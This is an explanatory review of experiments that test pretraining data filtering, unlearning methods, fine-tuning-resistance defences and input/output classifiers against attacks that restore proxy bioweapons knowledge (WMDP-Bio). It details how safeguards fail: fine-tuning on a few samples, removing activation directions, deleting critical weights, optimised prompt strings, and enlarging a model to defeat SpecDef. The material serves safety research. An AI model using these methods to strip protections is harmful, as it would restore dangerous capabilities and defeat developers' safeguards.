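# Experiments comparing pretraining filtering, unlearning and runtime safeguards

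## Three safeguards and how they can be tested against each other

A large language model learns from hundreds of billions of words of text, most of it from the web. Some of that text concerns viruses, toxins and laboratory methods, and a model trained on it might help someone build a biological weapon. A developer can try to prevent this before training, after training, and while the model is in use. Since 2024, several research groups have tested these different kinds of safeguards against the same attacks to find out which ones withstand them and for how long.

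In pretraining filtering, the developer searches the training data for text on a chosen subject, deletes it, and trains the model on what remains. Filtering can't change a model that has already been trained, so every test of the method requires training a new one.

Unlearning trains a finished model a little further on two sets of text: a forget set, containing knowledge the model should lose, and a retain set, containing knowledge it should keep. One frequently tested method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) towards a random direction when it processes the forget set.

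Circuit breaking is harder to classify. The developer builds it into the model's weights (its learned parameters) after training, but it takes effect during use. When the model processes harmful text, its activations no longer resemble those of the original model, and its output becomes garbled. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) count circuit breaking among eight unlearning methods, but it also works as a runtime safeguard.

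An external classifier is a separate model that reads prompts or outputs and blocks those it scores as harmful, without changing what the language model has learned.

These safeguards may behave differently under attack. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a quotation from earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who held that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) typically adds a thin "wrapper" and leaves the underlying capability intact. If so, unlearning mostly hides knowledge that filtering would have prevented the model from acquiring, and an attacker should find unlearning much easier to undo. This prediction needs to be tested by experiment.

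### Who attacks, and with what

Someone who uses a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, can write prompts and read answers. The developer can monitor both and apply a classifier to either. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model holds the parameters and can change them. Removing an external classifier then takes no skill, because it is a separate program that the attacker can simply not run. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats moderation, monitoring and access controls as inapplicable once the weights are public, so only safeguards in the weights remain.

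*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) treats attacks on weights and activations as relevant only to open-weight models, on the ground that users of closed models cannot access either. Che and colleagues reasonably apply them more widely, since some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models through a paid interface, and weights can leak.

An input attack changes only the prompt. The attacker may put a few solved examples before the question, or use a program to search for a string that gets the model to answer. Ordinary users of a hosted model can make only this kind of attack.

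An attack on internal activations adds small, optimised disturbances to the numbers inside the network while it runs, without changing the weights. It is a good test of whether the model still has knowledge that a safeguard is blocking. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, fit their disturbances to 32 questions and then test the model on others, so the disturbances are very unlikely to contain the answers.

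Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model further on text about the removed subject. Che and colleagues do this for at most 16 training steps on at most 128 examples, while O'Brien and colleagues train for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (words or fragments of words).

Benign fine-tuning uses unrelated text, which both of these groups take from Wikipedia. It can bring back suppressed knowledge, so an attacker with no biology data can try it, and an honest company can restore the knowledge by accident while adapting a model to its own business. For this reason, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for attacking open-weight models, treats accidental and malicious tampering as separate threats.

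Finally, a user can supply the missing knowledge. In an open-book test, the experimenter puts the passage that contains the answer in the prompt along with the question. The model only has to read the passage, so it can do well without anything in it breaking, even if it fails every question from memory. The test imitates a model with a search tool. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the research group that co-produced the paper of that name, compares it to a search that always finds the right document.

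### What stands in for dangerous biology

Publishing a test of real weapons knowledge would spread that knowledge, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses proxy questions. These cover knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues reasoned that a model that cannot answer them will probably lack the hazardous knowledge too.

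The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method. O'Brien and colleagues list six areas it covers: dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics, enhanced pandemic pathogens, viral vectors (viruses used to carry genes into cells), and wider access to biological agents. Before publication, subject experts flagged questions they thought sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology question.

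A collection of scientific papers accompanies the test. EleutherAI counts roughly 20,000 that contain biothreat proxy knowledge and 60,000 on general biology. Unlearning methods use the proxy papers as the forget set, O'Brien and colleagues used them to build their filter, and attackers fine-tune on them. Since the test questions come from the same papers, the simulated attacker has close to ideal data. A real attacker would have to assemble equivalent data on material that is actually dangerous, and Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the harmless version.

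The direct evidence that WMDP-Bio is a good proxy is limited but favorable. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and tested two models on them before and after unlearning. Each model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after. But this test covered only two models and one unlearning method, and the private questions came from the same writing process and had the same format as the public ones. The result supports using WMDP-Bio to measure what a model can recall, but it doesn't show whether the model could guide anyone through laboratory work. Li and colleagues also warn that a high score does not make a model unsafe.

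They put more trust in a low score, as a sign that the model likely lacks the knowledge needed. For an untouched model that seems fair. For a model with a safeguard it begs the question, because a low score is also what one would see if the safeguard had merely hidden the knowledge. (Some questions also give away their answers through the wording of the options, a flaw for which O'Brien and colleagues correct.)

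The test is hard, which is a problem for experiments with small models. Guessing among its four options yields 25%, and O'Brien and colleagues aimed only to exceed 50% with models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. A model a tenth of that size would probably score little better than chance on specialist virology, leaving a safeguard almost no knowledge to remove. Researchers with small models therefore choose a broader and easier target, such as medicine or general biology. Text on these subjects is plentiful, a small model learns enough from it for a safeguard's effect to be measurable, and researchers can safely discuss the material in full.

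Results from medicine are harder to generalize. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge from a small subset of documents, and medicine as a whole is not obviously like that.

### What a fair comparison needs

Two quantities recur in these studies. Tamper resistance is how much an attacker can modify the weights before the safeguard fails. Recovery cost is the training steps, tokens, computation or money an attacker needs to bring the safeguarded model back to the level of the unprotected one. Both depend heavily on how the experimenter sets up the attack.

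The safeguards should start from the same base model. This is easy for unlearning, and Che and colleagues applied all eight of their methods to one Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Filtering requires pretraining separate models that differ only in their data. O'Brien and colleagues kept the architecture and training settings identical, and repeated a little text in the filtered data so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

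The attack budget should also be the same, and it should be generous. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Few Steps Further* that the defender acts once, before release, while the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. They took six defences against harmful fine-tuning, continued an ordinary attack for three full passes through the data, and compared each defended model with an undefended one under the same attack. In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. That figure does not carry over to filtering, because these defences mostly protect a model's refusals rather than its ignorance of a subject. The method does carry over. They measured harm and ability at 21 points during the attack, since a single stopping point could have made a defence look stronger than it was.

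The number of training steps is a poor measure of an attack's size, because the number of tokens per step varies between experiments. One step in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues covers up to about 33,000 tokens (16 passages of 2,048). In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) use steps of about 262,000 tokens, eight times as many, and their tokens come from protein sequences instead of English.

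Even when every attack has the same budget, the experimenter has to tune the attack separately for each defence, because a learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) that defeats one defence may barely affect another. Hossain and colleagues run a search of 40 trials for every pairing of model and attack. They cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on tamper-resistant defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences resist several hundred. Sometimes an attacker can succeed by repeating an attack without tuning it. Qi and colleagues repeated a published attack on a defence called RepNoise five times, with the training examples in a different random order each time. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run left the model almost as harmful as one without the defence.

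Then there is the damage to everything else. A model that produces only noise is perfectly safe and perfectly useless. Che and colleagues build this into a single score:

$$S = \frac{(W_0 - W_1) - (U_0 - U_1)}{W_0 - W_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $W$ is accuracy on WMDP-Bio and $U$ is general ability, an average over two broad knowledge tests and one test of conversation. The subscript 0 marks the original model and 1 the model after unlearning. The original model scores 0. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model does no better than chance on WMDP-Bio and has lost no general ability. The TAR method held up best against tampering in these tests, with 36% accuracy on WMDP-Bio after the worst attack, but it scored 0.09 because the model could hardly write fluent text.

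An attacker can also ruin a model, so Hossain and colleagues accept an attack only if it lowers the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

Last, the experimenter has to define recovery. Maiwald and colleagues require the filtered model to match the unfiltered one on the same measure. EleutherAI uses the same threshold, calling a filter tamper-resistant if the filtered model still scores below the unfiltered baseline after the attack. Che and colleagues also count how many attacks raise the score by ten percentage points, a much lower threshold.

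Even a test that gets all of this right gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, since a better attack may exist. Qi and colleagues suggest following the way physical safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. An unprotected model scores 70% on a proxy test. Safeguards A and B each lower that score to 30% and reduce general ability by two points, so both score (40 − 2) / 45, or 0.84, on the formula above. An attacker then fine-tunes all three models on the same papers, with settings tuned for each model, and general ability stays steady throughout.

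| Fine-tuning steps (invented) | Unprotected | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 70% | 62% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 70% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 71% | 60% |

If recovery means a return to 70%, A recovers between 100 and 1,000 steps and B has not recovered by 10,000, so the attacker needs more than ten times as many steps against B. If recovery means a gain of ten points, B also recovers before step 1,000. An experimenter who stopped at 100 steps would have called B practically immune, and one who looked only at the final row would have reported a gap of 11 points.

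In a milder case, from tests by Che and colleagues, RMU and circuit breaking both lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy to 26%, and circuit breaking had the better overall score (0.96 against 0.84). But RMU did better after the most effective tampering attack, which raised accuracy to 57% for the RMU model and 66% for the circuit-broken one.

The table also leaves out the open-book test. Suppose that with the relevant passage in the prompt, A scores 33% and B scores 66%. A developer who hosts the model and gives it a search tool would now prefer A, because it scores lower on this test and users cannot exploit its weakness under fine-tuning. A developer who publishes the weights would still have reason to prefer B.

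## Unlearning methods and circuit breakers under the same attacks

RMU and circuit breaking both train a model to produce different activations on dangerous text. Neither method checks whether the model has lost any particular fact, which probably explains much of their behavior under attack.

### What the two methods train for

Write $h_\theta(x,t)$ for the activation vector that the model in training computes at one chosen layer when it reaches token $t$ of passage $x$. Write $h_0(x,t)$ for the vector that a frozen copy of the original model computes at the same place. RMU minimises

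$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\lVert h_\theta(x,t) - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\lVert h_\theta(x,t) - h_0(x,t)\rVert^2$$

The first term averages over passages from the forget set $D_f$. Here $u$ is a fixed random unit vector, and $c$ sets how far along it the activations should end up. The second term averages over the retain set $D_r$ and penalises any departure from the original activations, weighted by $\alpha$. Dividing by $|x|$, the number of tokens, stops long passages from counting more than short ones. Li and colleagues, who introduced RMU, train only the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it.

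In each training step, the developer runs a batch of forget passages through the model as far as the chosen layer and measures the distance from each activation to the target $cu$. The developer also runs a batch of retain passages through both the model and the frozen copy and measures the distance between the two results. Backpropagation then finds the small change to each trainable weight that would lower the combined loss, and the optimiser makes these changes.

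Real activation vectors in models of this size have about 4,000 entries, but this invented example uses two. Suppose the original activation on a forget passage is (4, −3) and the target is (6, 8), so the squared distance is 125. An update that moves the activation a tenth of the way, to (4.2, −1.9), lowers this to about 101. If the same update shifts an activation on a retain passage by 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 1,000, the second term rises by 10, which offsets about two fifths of that reduction. Later updates will partly reverse the shift on the retain passage.

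Circuit breaking, also known as representation rerouting, has no fixed target:

$$L_{\text{CB}} = a\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\max(0,\ \cos(h_\theta, h_0))\big] \;+\; b\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\lVert h_\theta - h_0\rVert$$

The cosine is 1 when the current and original activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Because the first term uses the maximum of the cosine and 0, it stops changing the activations once they reach a right angle. The second term again keeps the activations on retained text close to their original values. The weights $a$ and $b$ balance the two terms, and the original recipe shifts weight from the first to the second during training.

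Each step of circuit breaking runs both batches through both models. Suppose that, partway through training, the activation on the forget passage has turned from (4, −3) to (5, 0). The cosine between these vectors is 20/25, or 0.8, and the update turns the activation further from (4, −3). If it reaches (3, 4), the cosine is 0 and the passage no longer adds to the loss. The later layers now receive input unlike any in pretraining, and the output becomes garbled.

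A model can satisfy either objective without forgetting, by recognising the subject and adding a large vector to its activations. In the example, adding (60, 80) to the original (4, −3) gives (64, 77), and the cosine between the new vector and the old one is only 0.05. The circuit-breaking loss is then almost zero, but subtracting (60, 80) recovers the original vector exactly. Sondej and Yang (2025) make this objection to the cosine loss in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. RMU makes the same solution easy, because its target is one fixed vector for every forget passage.

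The retain term also favors hiding dangerous knowledge over removing it. Ordinary and dangerous biology share most of their vocabulary and much of their reasoning, so the easiest way to preserve ordinary biology is to leave the computations for both intact. RMU also doesn't change the layers after the chosen one. These points show only that the objectives permit hiding, and experiments are needed to find out whether trained models hide knowledge in this way.

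### Eight methods and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained a model with each of their eight methods, using 1,600 passages from the WMDP-Bio forget set and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages as the retain set, and saved it at eight points during training. Adding a version of TAR released by its developers brought the total to 65 models.

Every model faced 11 attacks. Five changed only the input: three automated searches for a string of tokens, one method in which a second model rewrites the prompt, and one prompt written by hand. The other six tampered with the model. Two disturbed its internal activations, one deleted weights, and one fine-tuned it on Wikipedia. The last two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one by changing all the weights and the other through LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

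The table lists the best version of each method, ordered by the unlearning score defined in the previous section. The last three columns show accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

| Method | Unlearning score | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PullBack & proJect (PB&J) | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
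| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation Noising (RepNoise) | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Gradient Difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| No unlearning | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% |

Circuit breaking appears very effective against attackers who can only write prompts. The best of five input attacks gained two points, while tampering gained 40. ELM had almost the same unlearning score as circuit breaking, but under tampering it ended with exactly the same score as the unprotected model. Gradient Difference, like TAR, hardly counts as a working defence, because the model struggled to write fluent text afterwards.

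The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Within the full budget, accuracy rose by more than 30 points for every method that had kept the model useful.

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering attacks could help developers predict the effect of prompts that nobody has thought of yet. For each model, they compared the better of the two attacks that fine-tuned it on biology papers with the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied attacks that the researchers building the defences had not seen, and fine-tuning was at least as strong as these on 60 of the 65. So if fine-tuning recovers little, a developer has some reason to expect that prompts will also recover little.

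This estimate is cautious, and usually far too cautious to use as a forecast. For circuit breaking, it would have put the danger from prompts at 66% when the best prompt reached 28%. Milder tampering (disturbing activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia) tracked the input attacks better, tending to succeed on the same models. Adding tampering results to a regression predicting the worst input attack modestly raised the correlation, from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors. Correlations with the Institute's attacks were weaker, though deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia still had some predictive value.

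Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in attack success across the 65 models, which suggests that quite different attacks exploit related weaknesses. But nearly all of the models are snapshots from eight training runs on one Llama model, so they are not independent, and Che and colleagues decline to treat their p-values as formal tests. When they tested nine other models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply, they found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and input attacks, though nine models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

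### Whether the knowledge was still there

Rapid recovery suggests that the knowledge was still in the model, since a model can hardly learn specialist virology from one update on 64 passages. But part of the recovery could be new learning, because the attackers trained on biology papers, some of which came from the collection used to create the test questions.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already designed a test to exclude this. They start from a strict definition. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

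$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about the other. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. They collect facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the dates of different events, and apply unlearning to all of them. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on four fifths of the facts, the set $T$, and tests it on the remaining fifth, $V$. If accuracy on $V$ rises, the knowledge must have still been in the weights after unlearning, and training on $T$ only made it accessible again.

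In each dataset, $T$ held 628 facts and $V$ held 157. The attacker made up to six passes through $T$, tried six learning rates and kept the best result, and the researchers averaged over two splits. Three datasets covered facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from a broad knowledge test, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. The researchers applied unlearning to the model using plain sentences and tested it with multiple-choice questions, to make sure they were measuring knowledge and not familiarity with a format.

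They tried RMU, Gradient Difference and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that cost at most 5% of accuracy on retained subjects. The measure of success is a ratio:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

For knowledge from pretraining, accuracy after the attack was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy in every case. This ratio slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is 81% of the way from chance to the original score. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still there. Stronger unlearning did not help much. On the dataset of years, the researchers increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the subjects the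 model was meant to retain had fallen to 25%, and the attack still recovered much of the forgotten material.

A fourth dataset gave a different result. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years and taught them to the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. To confirm that these facts were close to independent, they trained an untouched model on four fifths of the birth years, and its accuracy on the rest never exceeded 31.2%. RMU failed again on this dataset, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%. Since guessing guarantees a rate of at least 25%, these two methods seem to have removed nearly all of the inserted information. Studies that insert fictional facts and then unlearn them may therefore greatly overstate how well unlearning removes what a model learned in pretraining.

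Failing this test is strong evidence that knowledge remains, but passing it would be weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. A method could in principle hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that recovering some facts would not help recover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build a hard case of this kind, a model with some people's birthdays hidden and others still accessible, and the attack raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%.

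Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested whether unlearning removes knowledge. If it does, it should hold up far better under attack than refusal training. They compared three protections for Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on WMDP-Bio: the RMU model released by Li and colleagues; negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from unwanted answers; and, as a baseline, direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of teaching a model to refuse.

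| Attack on Zephyr-7B | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set samples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting a few critical weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

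The unprotected model scored 64.4%. Training on ten samples of general biology, designed to exclude the material the models were meant to forget, brought the RMU model within three points of that score. Training on 1,000 samples fully restored all three models. RMU was mostly easier to undo than ordinary refusal training.

The most informative result comes from removing directions, which returned the RMU model to its original level without changing any weights or teaching it anything. RMU had left the knowledge intact and covered it with something that a simple subtraction removes, much as in the two-number example above. The calculation requires comparing the unlearned model with the original, and an attacker who had the original wouldn't need the attack, but Łucki and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can produce a substitute for the original. Deleting weights supports the same conclusion,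 since the critical ones for RMU made up 0.9% of the total.

The optimised text matters more for hosted models because it works through the prompt alone, although finding it requires access to the weights. Li and colleagues had reported that RMU withstood an attack of this type, but Łucki and colleagues adapted the attack to the way RMU works, optimised it on six questions, and gained 24 points. The recovered model was better at multiple choice than at conversation, where it could discuss the questions again but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Its 54% on the test therefore probably overstates how useful it would be.

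Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning and refusal training share the same weaknesses. This is true of RMU, but NPO resisted the attacks better than the other two methods in every row of the table. However, NPO also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.1% to 52.1%.

### Unlearning more selectively

Some researchers have since tried to fix these weaknesses by removing the knowledge more precisely. Others accept that it may remain and try to make fine-tuning fail.

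Sondej and Yang take the first course. They argue that unlearning fails because it mostly damages what harmful and harmless facts have in common. When they made a small Llama model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris, the update acted 84% as strongly on the fact that the capital of Spain is Madrid. An attacker who then trains the model on harmless facts repairs the shared part, which also restores the forgotten fact. This would explain why training on $T$ restores $V$.

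Their remedy, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), changes how the training step computes its update. For a given weight matrix, an ordinary update multiplies the incoming activation $a$ by the gradient $g$ at the output. CIR first strips both of whatever is common across the training texts:

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\tilde{g}\,\tilde{a}^{\top}, \qquad \tilde{a} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{24}(a'\cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

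Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a'$ is the activation without its component along the average activation, and $p_1$ to $p_{24}$ are the 24 directions in which activations vary most from text to text. The method treats the gradient the same way, but with 36 directions. The remainder should be specific to the fact in question. The loss resembles that of circuit breaking but uses the dot product instead of the cosine, so adding a large irrelevant vector no longer lowers the loss.

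On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Sondej and Yang report that CIR lowered accuracy after an attack by over 30 times as much as circuit breaking, the better of two baselines, while disrupting general performance 30 times less. For biology, they report that CIR lowered accuracy by 80 times as much. The attack followed Deeb and Roger's design of fine-tuning the model on facts other than those in the test, but used 100 passes, many more than the original study, over far fewer facts.

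The multiple for accuracy reduction is large and unstable because circuit breaking had almost no effect after the attack, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. If one method lowers accuracy by 40 points and another by half a point, the ratio is 80, but if the weaker method lowers it by a full point, the ratio is 40. The multiple for disruption largely reflects the stopping rules. The researchers stopped CIR when its loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed the baselines a 3% rise because they had barely unlearned anything at 0.1%. The looser limit favored the baselines, but it also fixes the ratio at about 30.

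The test was also small. The biology results come from 112 questions, of which the attacker trains on 80%, so the score apparently comes from the other 22 or so. The forget set contained three short sentences per question, each paraphrasing the answer. CIR may well be good at erasing listed facts, and takes under three seconds of computing time per fact. But a developer worried about biological weapons needs to erase a whole field, which Sondej and Yang acknowledge would take orders of magnitude more facts and a dataset that is dangerous to publish. They did not compare CIR with RMU.

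Their most useful finding may be a rule of thumb from 50 unlearning runs. Unlearning that occurred before the model's loss on retained text rose by 0.1% survived the attack, but most of the unlearning after that point was reversed. They suggest that Deeb and Roger found so little robustness because that study allowed a 5% drop in accuracy. The two percentages are not comparable, since the 0.1% refers to training loss, but the explanation is plausible.

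### Making fine-tuning fail

Training-resistance methods aim to make the attacker's fine-tuning slow or unstable. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier defences by fine-tuning each model on WMDP-Bio material until it scored 60%. They used five learning rates, with three runs at each. The table shows the average number of steps for some of these defences, with the average final accuracy in brackets where it stayed below 60%.

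| Defence | Accuracy at start | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 48% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | 300 (59.5%) | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 26% | 510 (56%) | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 510 (47%) | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28% | 510 (51%) | 40 | 46 |
| TAR | 29% | 510 (31%) | 66 | 66 |
| Pretraining filtering | 41% | not tested | 510 (48%) | 126 |

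TAR looks nearly unbreakable at the lowest learning rate, but at the highest it lasts 66 steps. RMU and circuit breaking last 23 steps at the highest rate, hardly longer than a model with no defence. The filtered model lasts longest, but it comes from O'Brien and colleagues and has a different architecture and training history, so its row is only a rough comparison.

Rosati and colleagues then built their own defence based on optimisation theory. Gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below roughly $2/\sigma_{\max}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the loss (how quickly its slope changes as the weights change). Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its input) in a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay practically the same but the curvature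 becomes enormous. Training at a normal learning rate then ruins the model, while a rate low enough to be stable is too low for it to learn anything.

They applied SpecDef to an ELM model with a multiplier of 10,000. In every run at all five learning rates, the attack destroyed the model's general ability within about ten steps, while accuracy on WMDP-Bio was still at or below 20%. They rightly count this as a success for the defence, although the attacker can always download a fresh copy and try something else.

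The same paper also proves that an attacker who understands the defence can restore normal training by enlarging the model. If the defender has raised the largest singular value to $M$, the attacker can bring it down to $M^{1/k}$ by adding at most $k-1$ layers for each original one. With $M$ at 10,000 and $k$ at 4, the result is 10. The number of layers the attacker needs to add therefore grows only with the logarithm of $M$. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing convergence, and the researchers present SpecDef as protection against accidental or unskilled misuse. Even for that purpose, it has the drawback of obstructing all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind for which many people download open-weight models.

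Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, try to be more selective. They point out that high curvature alone doesn't guarantee slow learning, since an attacker can still make quick progress wherever the loss on harmful text slopes steeply. Their method, BECON, therefore adds the goals of flattening that loss around the released weights, so that a step in any direction reduces it only slightly, and raising the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

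In the biology test, they added BECON to NPO on Zephyr-7B and fine-tuned the resulting model on samples from the WMDP-Bio forget set. They report one minus accuracy, so higher is better. After three passes of relearning, plain NPO had fallen from 0.74 to 0.49, while NPO with BECON stayed at 0.74. After relearning on 60 samples, plain NPO scored 0.37 and NPO with BECON scored 0.64, meaning the attacker reached 63% and 36% accuracy respectively.

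This improves on NPO at the same budget, but 60 samples is a tiny attack. Deeb and Roger's attacker had 628 facts, and O'Brien and colleagues trained on 305 million tokens. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues ran longer attacks, fine-tuning a Llama 2 model on harmful instructions and counting harmful responses. With BECON, the rate of harmful responses was 1% after five passes through the data, 27% after 20 and 52.5% after 100. With RepNoise, the older defence, it was 16% after 20 passes and 56% after 100. Nguyen and colleagues describe their method as slowing harmful fine-tuning, not preventing it.

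## External filters and classifiers compared with unlearning

A developer who hosts a model can screen its inputs and outputs without changing its weights. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested how much of unlearning's measured success this screening could reproduce. They used very simple guardrails, either an instruction placed before the user's question or a filter that checked the question or the answer. They assumed an attacker who could only send questions to a hosted model and would not try to jailbreak it.

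### Simple guardrails on unlearning tests

Earlier researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to forget the Harry Potter books, and scored its familiarity with them from 0 to 5 on 300 questions. Thaker and colleagues instead told the original model to answer as if it had never known the books. This halved its score, though 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it more. With the same instruction, GPT-4 scored lower than any of the fine-tuned Llama models, but this is weak evidence about the methods because the models differ. The instruction also lowered the Llama model's score on a test of common sense from 57.7% to 18.9%, while 120 steps of fine-tuning lowered it by only two points.

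The second test, TOFU, has 4,000 questions about invented authors. Experimenters train a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10%. The instruction changed nothing here, so Thaker and colleagues checked the model's answers instead. They asked GPT-4 whether each answer concerned a listed author, and this check blocked 92% to 98% of the answers it should have blocked and hardly any others. A keyword search for the authors' names did about as well, because nearly every question names exactly one author, and this makes TOFU a poor test of unlearning.

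Thaker and colleagues used a different guardrail for WMDP because its questions are multiple choice and a filter can't judge a single-letter answer. They had a Llama 2 model decide whether each question was about a subject such as biology and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If a question was on such a subject but unsuitable for the exam, they told the main model to give a random wrong answer. They also trained a linear classifier on half of the test questions and tested it on the other half. The figures for RMU and SSD, an older unlearning method, come from Li and colleagues.

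| Safeguard | WMDP-Bio | College biology | Virology | Broad knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 68.1% | 52.4% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 63.2% | 25.9% | 57.1% |
| SSD | 50.2% | 46.5% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Instruction | 48.7% | 54.9% | 41.6% | 46.1% |
| Input filter | 47.5% | 66.7% | 48.2% | 56.6% |
| Trained classifier | 31.7% | 69.4% | 49.4% | 54.1% |

Thaker and colleagues conclude that simple guardrails can achieve results comparable to fine-tuning. On WMDP-Bio, this overstates how well the untrained filter did, since it left accuracy 16 points higher than RMU did. The filter probably caught between a quarter and two fifths of the dangerous questions, depending on how well the main model followed the instruction to answer wrongly.

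The trained classifier looks much better, since it matched RMU on WMDP-Bio and preserved accuracy on ordinary virology, which RMU reduced to chance. However, its forbidden training questions all came from WMDP and its permitted ones from another exam, so it may have learned to tell the two exams apart by their style. Thaker and colleagues are also cautious about the result. When they trained the classifier on the WMDP papers instead, it did no better than chance on the questions.

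The models Thaker and colleagues used are long out of date, but their criticism of unlearning tests still applies. A researcher who looks only at a model's answers to ordinary questions can't distinguish unlearning from a competent filter. Researchers would have to attack the model to find an advantage for unlearning, and Thaker and colleagues did not test any attacks.

### Newer filters on the same questions

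Two years later, *ICCU* reran the input filter with newer models and got similar results. With Qwen3-14B, the filter refused 47% of WMDP-Bio questions and 28% of the questions on a general knowledge test. With Llama 3 8B, it refused 40% and 15%.

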